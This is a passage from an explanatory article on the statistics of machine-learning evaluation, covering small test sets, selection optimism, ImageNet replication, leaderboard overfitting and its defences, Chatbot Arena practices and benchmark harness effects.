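| ConvNeXt-T | 0.938 | 0.970 |
| Swin-T | 0.950 | 0.969 |
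| VGG-16 | 0.906 | 0.957 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.909 | 0.949 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.946 | 0.946 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.846 | 0.909 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.790 | 0.893 |

Vangala and colleagues report a spread of 0.026 AUROC between the fine-tuned networks and contrast it with the average change of 0.044 from fine-tuning. But the fine-tuned scores in their own results run from 0.893 to 0.974, a spread of 0.081. The spread is close to 0.026 only among the best six networks, which lie within 0.028 of each other. These data therefore cast doubt on the claim that the choice of network matters less than how it is trained.

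A ranking of the top six networks would be little help in choosing one for new patients, although the results do support placing ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0 below the leaders. Paired DeLong tests found no significant difference between most pairs of networks, and the scores of the best three are within 0.005 of each other, about as much as one network's score varied between seeds. The order also depends on the training method, since DenseNet-121 came second when frozen and sixth after fine-tuning.

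The same study found a problem that no confidence interval would reveal. A model that saw only file properties, such as image dimensions and compression settings, reached 99.2% balanced accuracy in cross-validation on the training images but 49.6% on the official test images, no better than guessing. The dataset's makers had evidently processed the training images of healthy and sick children differently. Two earlier studies had pooled all the images, split them afresh, and reported accuracies of 93.7% and 98.8%. In the later study, the network with the highest AUROC was 85.8% accurate on the official test set. The studies used different models, so the difference in processing may not explain the whole gap in accuracy, but a random split of the pooled images would let a network exploit it.

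### Nineteen models on 92 pairs

Test sets can be even smaller when each label takes hours of expert time. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) introduces a benchmark that measures whether AI models can judge research proposals in AI safety. Each item is a pair of proposals, and a model is right if it picks the one that an experienced researcher scored higher. Guessing gives 50%. The best of 19 models, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs, and the researchers agreed with one another on an estimated 77%.

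A score of 60% on 92 pairs is about 55 correct answers, with a Wilson interval of roughly 50% to 69%. Each model was asked about each pair four times, with the proposals in both orders and with and without the question that had prompted them. The average of the four probabilities determined one choice per pair, so the sample size is 92, not 368. In nine of 184 cases, Fable 5 refused to answer one of these versions, and a fixed rule substituted its answer to a similar query or, if there was none, another model's answer.

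The highest of the 19 scores, 60%, is about 1.9 standard errors above guessing, which would be on the edge of significance if it were the only score. The standard error for a guesser on 92 pairs is 5.2 points, so the formula for equally good models predicts that the best of 19 independent guessers would score 59.6% on average and the worst 40.4%. The real scores ran from 41% to 60%, with a standard deviation of 5.1 points, almost exactly the 5.2 expected from guessing.

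The match does not prove that all 19 models were guessing. Models judging the same pairs probably make positively correlated errors, in which case guessers' scores would be closer together than these were. Fable 5 was also right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose two proposals answered different questions, which a guesser would achieve in fewer than one attempt in a thousand. That leaves only about 4 correct answers on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues think that on those pairs the models paid too much attention to how well each proposal answered the question, which the researchers had been told to disregard. This is plausible, but it rests on 18 pairs, and the split may have been chosen partly after seeing the results.

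The pairs are not independent either. The 92 pairs draw on 50 proposals, four of which appear ten times each, and one researcher supplied the labels for 38 pairs. If a model's results on pairs that share one of those four proposals have a correlation of 0.2, the benchmark gives only about as much information as 52 independent pairs, and the interval widens to about 47% to 73%. The value of 0.2 is an assumption, used to illustrate how easily the repeated proposals could matter. Haiku 4.5, an older and smaller model, did surprisingly well on the full benchmark, but its advantage shrank noticeably when Baig and colleagues removed those four proposals.

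Small changes in the instructions also changed the winner:

| Instructions | Fable 5 | Kimi K3 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scoring guide | 46% | 58% | 46% |
| With the researchers' scoring guide (the headline result) | 60% | 59% | 51% |
| With the guide, but asked for the model's own opinion | 60% | 60% | 62% |
| With the guide and examples of past judgements | 59% | 66% | 41% |

Baig and colleagues preferred the second row because models given examples tended to pick up crude rules about which techniques each researcher liked. Still, anyone free to choose a row after seeing the results could call any of the three models the best.

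Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, two of the newest models tested, scored 51% and 48%, although both were then among the strongest on general tests of AI agents. They may be no better than older models at this task, but 92 pairs are too few to establish that. Distinguishing a true accuracy of 60% from chance with 80% power takes about 190 independent pairs. Distinguishing a 60% model from a 55% one takes about 1,250 if they disagree on 40% of pairs. Baig and colleagues warn that ranking the models on so few pairs is difficult.

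The 17-point gap between Fable 5 and the human experts is better supported. It is about 2.5 times its standard error if we treat the two percentages as separate samples. But the human figure also depends on which pairs remained when Baig and colleagues limited how often a proposal could appear. Other ways of choosing the pairs gave human figures between 70% and 82%.

### Large test sets, used for years

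The evidence so far suggests that published rankings are mostly noise, but two studies from 2019 suggest that this is not true of rankings on large test sets, even ones that thousands of people had used repeatedly.

Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, studied more than 100 machine-learning competitions on the website Kaggle. Contestants can submit predictions many times, and each time they see a public score from one part of the test set. The final ranking uses private scores from the rest, which stay hidden until the competition ends. If contestants had tuned their models to quirks of the public cases, public scores would be consistently better than private ones. Roelofs and colleagues found little sign of this in most competitions. The clearest exceptions tended to have small test sets, or public and private cases from different sources.

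For years, computer vision researchers had reported accuracy on the same 50,000 ImageNet images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) collected 10,000 new images, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and tested dozens of published models on them. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. On a similar new test set for CIFAR-10, it fell by 3 to 15 points.

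The drop in accuracy on the new images was far larger than sampling error, since a model with 70% accuracy has a standard error of 0.2 points on 50,000 images and 0.5 on 10,000. Recht and colleagues argued that the drop did not come from years of choosing models by their score on the old images, because the models kept almost the same order. Each additional point of accuracy on the old images went with about 1.1 points on the new ones for ImageNet and about 1.7 for CIFAR-10. If researchers had been fitting the old test set, the newest and highest-scoring models should have lost the most, but they lost the least.

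Recht and colleagues attributed the drop in accuracy to the new images being slightly harder. ImageNet's makers had asked several people whether each candidate image showed the object in question, and kept the images that most of them accepted. When Recht and colleagues chose only the new images that people accepted most often, the drop disappeared.

In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) traced most of the drop to a form of selection optimism. Recht and colleagues had matched old and new images by acceptance rate, but each rate was noisy because it came from only a few people. The pool of new images contained many poor ones, so a new image with a high measured rate was on average a little less clear than its rate implied, and the matched sets were not equally difficult. After correcting for this, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that only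 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained.

These studies support the rankings on large benchmarks but undermine the accuracy scores. A shift in difficulty lowered every model's accuracy by a similar amount, so it cancelled out when models were compared, just as luck shared by two models does in a paired test. The usual confidence interval around a reported accuracy of 76% would have been less than a percentage point wide, and would not have accounted for the shift.

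### Leaderboards that reveal less

Kaggle's contestants could have exploited the public leaderboard more than they did, because its scores can be used to extract information about the test labels. Suppose the cases have two equally common classes, and someone submits 500 sets of random guesses. Each set scores slightly above or below 50% by luck. The contestant reverses the guesses in every set that scored below 50%, then takes a majority vote of all 500. Each set now agrees with the public labels slightly more often than not, and the vote combines these small advantages. The table shows the vote's approximate public score, though its true accuracy is 50% in every case.

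| Public test cases | Best single set of the 500 | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 54.8% | 71% |
| 10,000 | 51.5% | 57% |
| 50,000 | 50.7% | 53% |

Picking the best of K random submissions inflates the score in proportion to m(K), which grows slowly, while combining the feedback from all of them inflates it in proportion to the square root of K, which grows much faster. A team can unintentionally produce some of this larger inflation by keeping every change that raised the public score and building the next model on it.

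The Ladder, which Blum and Hardt proposed in 2015, limits how much contestants can learn from each submission. The leaderboard shows a new score only when it beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin, and rounds the score to that margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. With a margin of 1 point and a previous best of 85%, submissions that score 85.6% and 70% both get a result of 85%. The attack above fails because nearly all the random submissions get the same result, so the contestant can't tell which ones to reverse. Blum and Hardt proved that the error in the leaderboard's best score grows only very slowly with the number of submissions. They also gave a version that sets the margin automatically from the paired standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best one.

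The reusable holdout, which Dwork and colleagues described in *Science* in the same year, answers a wider range of questions. The team keeps a training set that it can examine freely and a holdout that it can query only through an algorithm:

1. The team asks for the accuracy of some model.
2. The algorithm computes it on both the training set and the holdout.
3. If the two agree to within a threshold, to which the algorithm adds a little random noise, it returns the training accuracy. The team already knew that number, so it learns almost nothing about the holdout.
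4. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout accuracy with some noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget of such answers.

Suppose the threshold is 4 points. If a model scores 72% on the training set and 71% on the holdout, the team receives 72%. If it scores 80% on the training set and 70% on the holdout, it has overfitted, and the team receives 70% plus a small amount of noise. The noise keeps any single case from having much influence on the answers, which makes a mathematical guarantee possible.

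Dwork and colleagues tested the reusable holdout on random data, with 10,000 cases in each set and 10,000 variables unrelated to the label. Choosing variables by repeatedly checking them against an ordinary holdout produced a classifier that scored about 63% on that holdout, although its true accuracy was 50%. With the reusable holdout, the reported accuracy stayed near 50%.

Both methods control selection optimism in the reported score, but they also hide small differences between models. A Ladder with a 1-point margin will not separate two models half a point apart. On a small test set the margin or the noise would have to be large, so neither method can make up for having only a few hundred cases.

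### Language-model leaderboards

Many comparisons of language models rely on Chatbot Arena, a website where people see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Each model gets a score based on these votes, and a 10-point lead means winning about 51.4% of the time. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, found that some companies had tested many private versions of a model on the site and published only the result they liked. Meta had tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one model, and the copies' scores differed by 17 points. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis.

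With 27 equally good versions, m(K) is about 2.0. If each score has a standard error of 5 points, the highest score will be about 10 points too high on average. An interval computed only from the winning version's votes doesn't account for this bias and would be centered too high, so readers need to know how many versions competed. Fresh votes after the release would gradually remove the bias, as a new test set does.

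A developer can also gain by choosing the test conditions. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark in which AI agents have to work out the rules of unfamiliar environments. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two results for the same model. The model scored 62.7% with the organisation's standard software, which lets a model carry its own notes forward, and 99.9% with software that also preserves its internal reasoning between requests. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, OpenAI based its launch claims on the higher figure and later revised five of its published metrics. Both scores may be accurate for the conditions in which they were measured. The 37-point difference is not due to sampling, so a reader could not tell from a narrow interval around one score that the other existed.

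### Test-set size and the number of candidates

The selection formulas predict both the results of the medical-paper audits and those of the ImageNet and Kaggle studies, although the two sets of results seem to conflict on whether published comparisons can be trusted. The table shows how much the best score overstates its true value, on average, when all candidates are equally good and any two disagree on 10% of the test cases.

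| Test cases | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 points | 5.6 points | 7.2 points |
| 500 | 1.5 points | 2.5 points | 3.2 points |
| 5,000 | 0.5 points | 0.8 points | 1.0 points |
| 50,000 | 0.15 points | 0.25 points | 0.3 points |

A team that tried ten variants of its method on the median MICCAI test set, which has 500 images, would gain about 1.5 points from luck. That is more than the median gap of 1 point that the papers reported. On 50,000 images, the best of 1,000 variants would gain only 0.3 points from luck. The size of the test set matters much more than the number of candidates.

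The optimism is smaller still when the models being compared are similar. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania and colleagues (2019) found that published ImageNet models agree with each other much more than their accuracies alone would imply. They offered this as one reason the benchmark had remained useful despite heavy reuse of its test set.

Whether the ranking is right depends on how far apart the models' true accuracies are. If those accuracies have a standard deviation of 1 point, a 500-image test set has a reliability of 0.5 at this level of disagreement, and the order of neighbouring models is close to random. With 50,000 images the reliability is 0.99. ImageNet models from different years also differed by many points, so their order would have held on a much smaller test set. In TASTE, the variance of the 19 scores is about what sampling noise alone would produce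 if the models' errors were independent. Under that assumption, the estimated reliability is close to zero, and the best estimate of the top model's true accuracy is close to the average of all 19, which was 52%.
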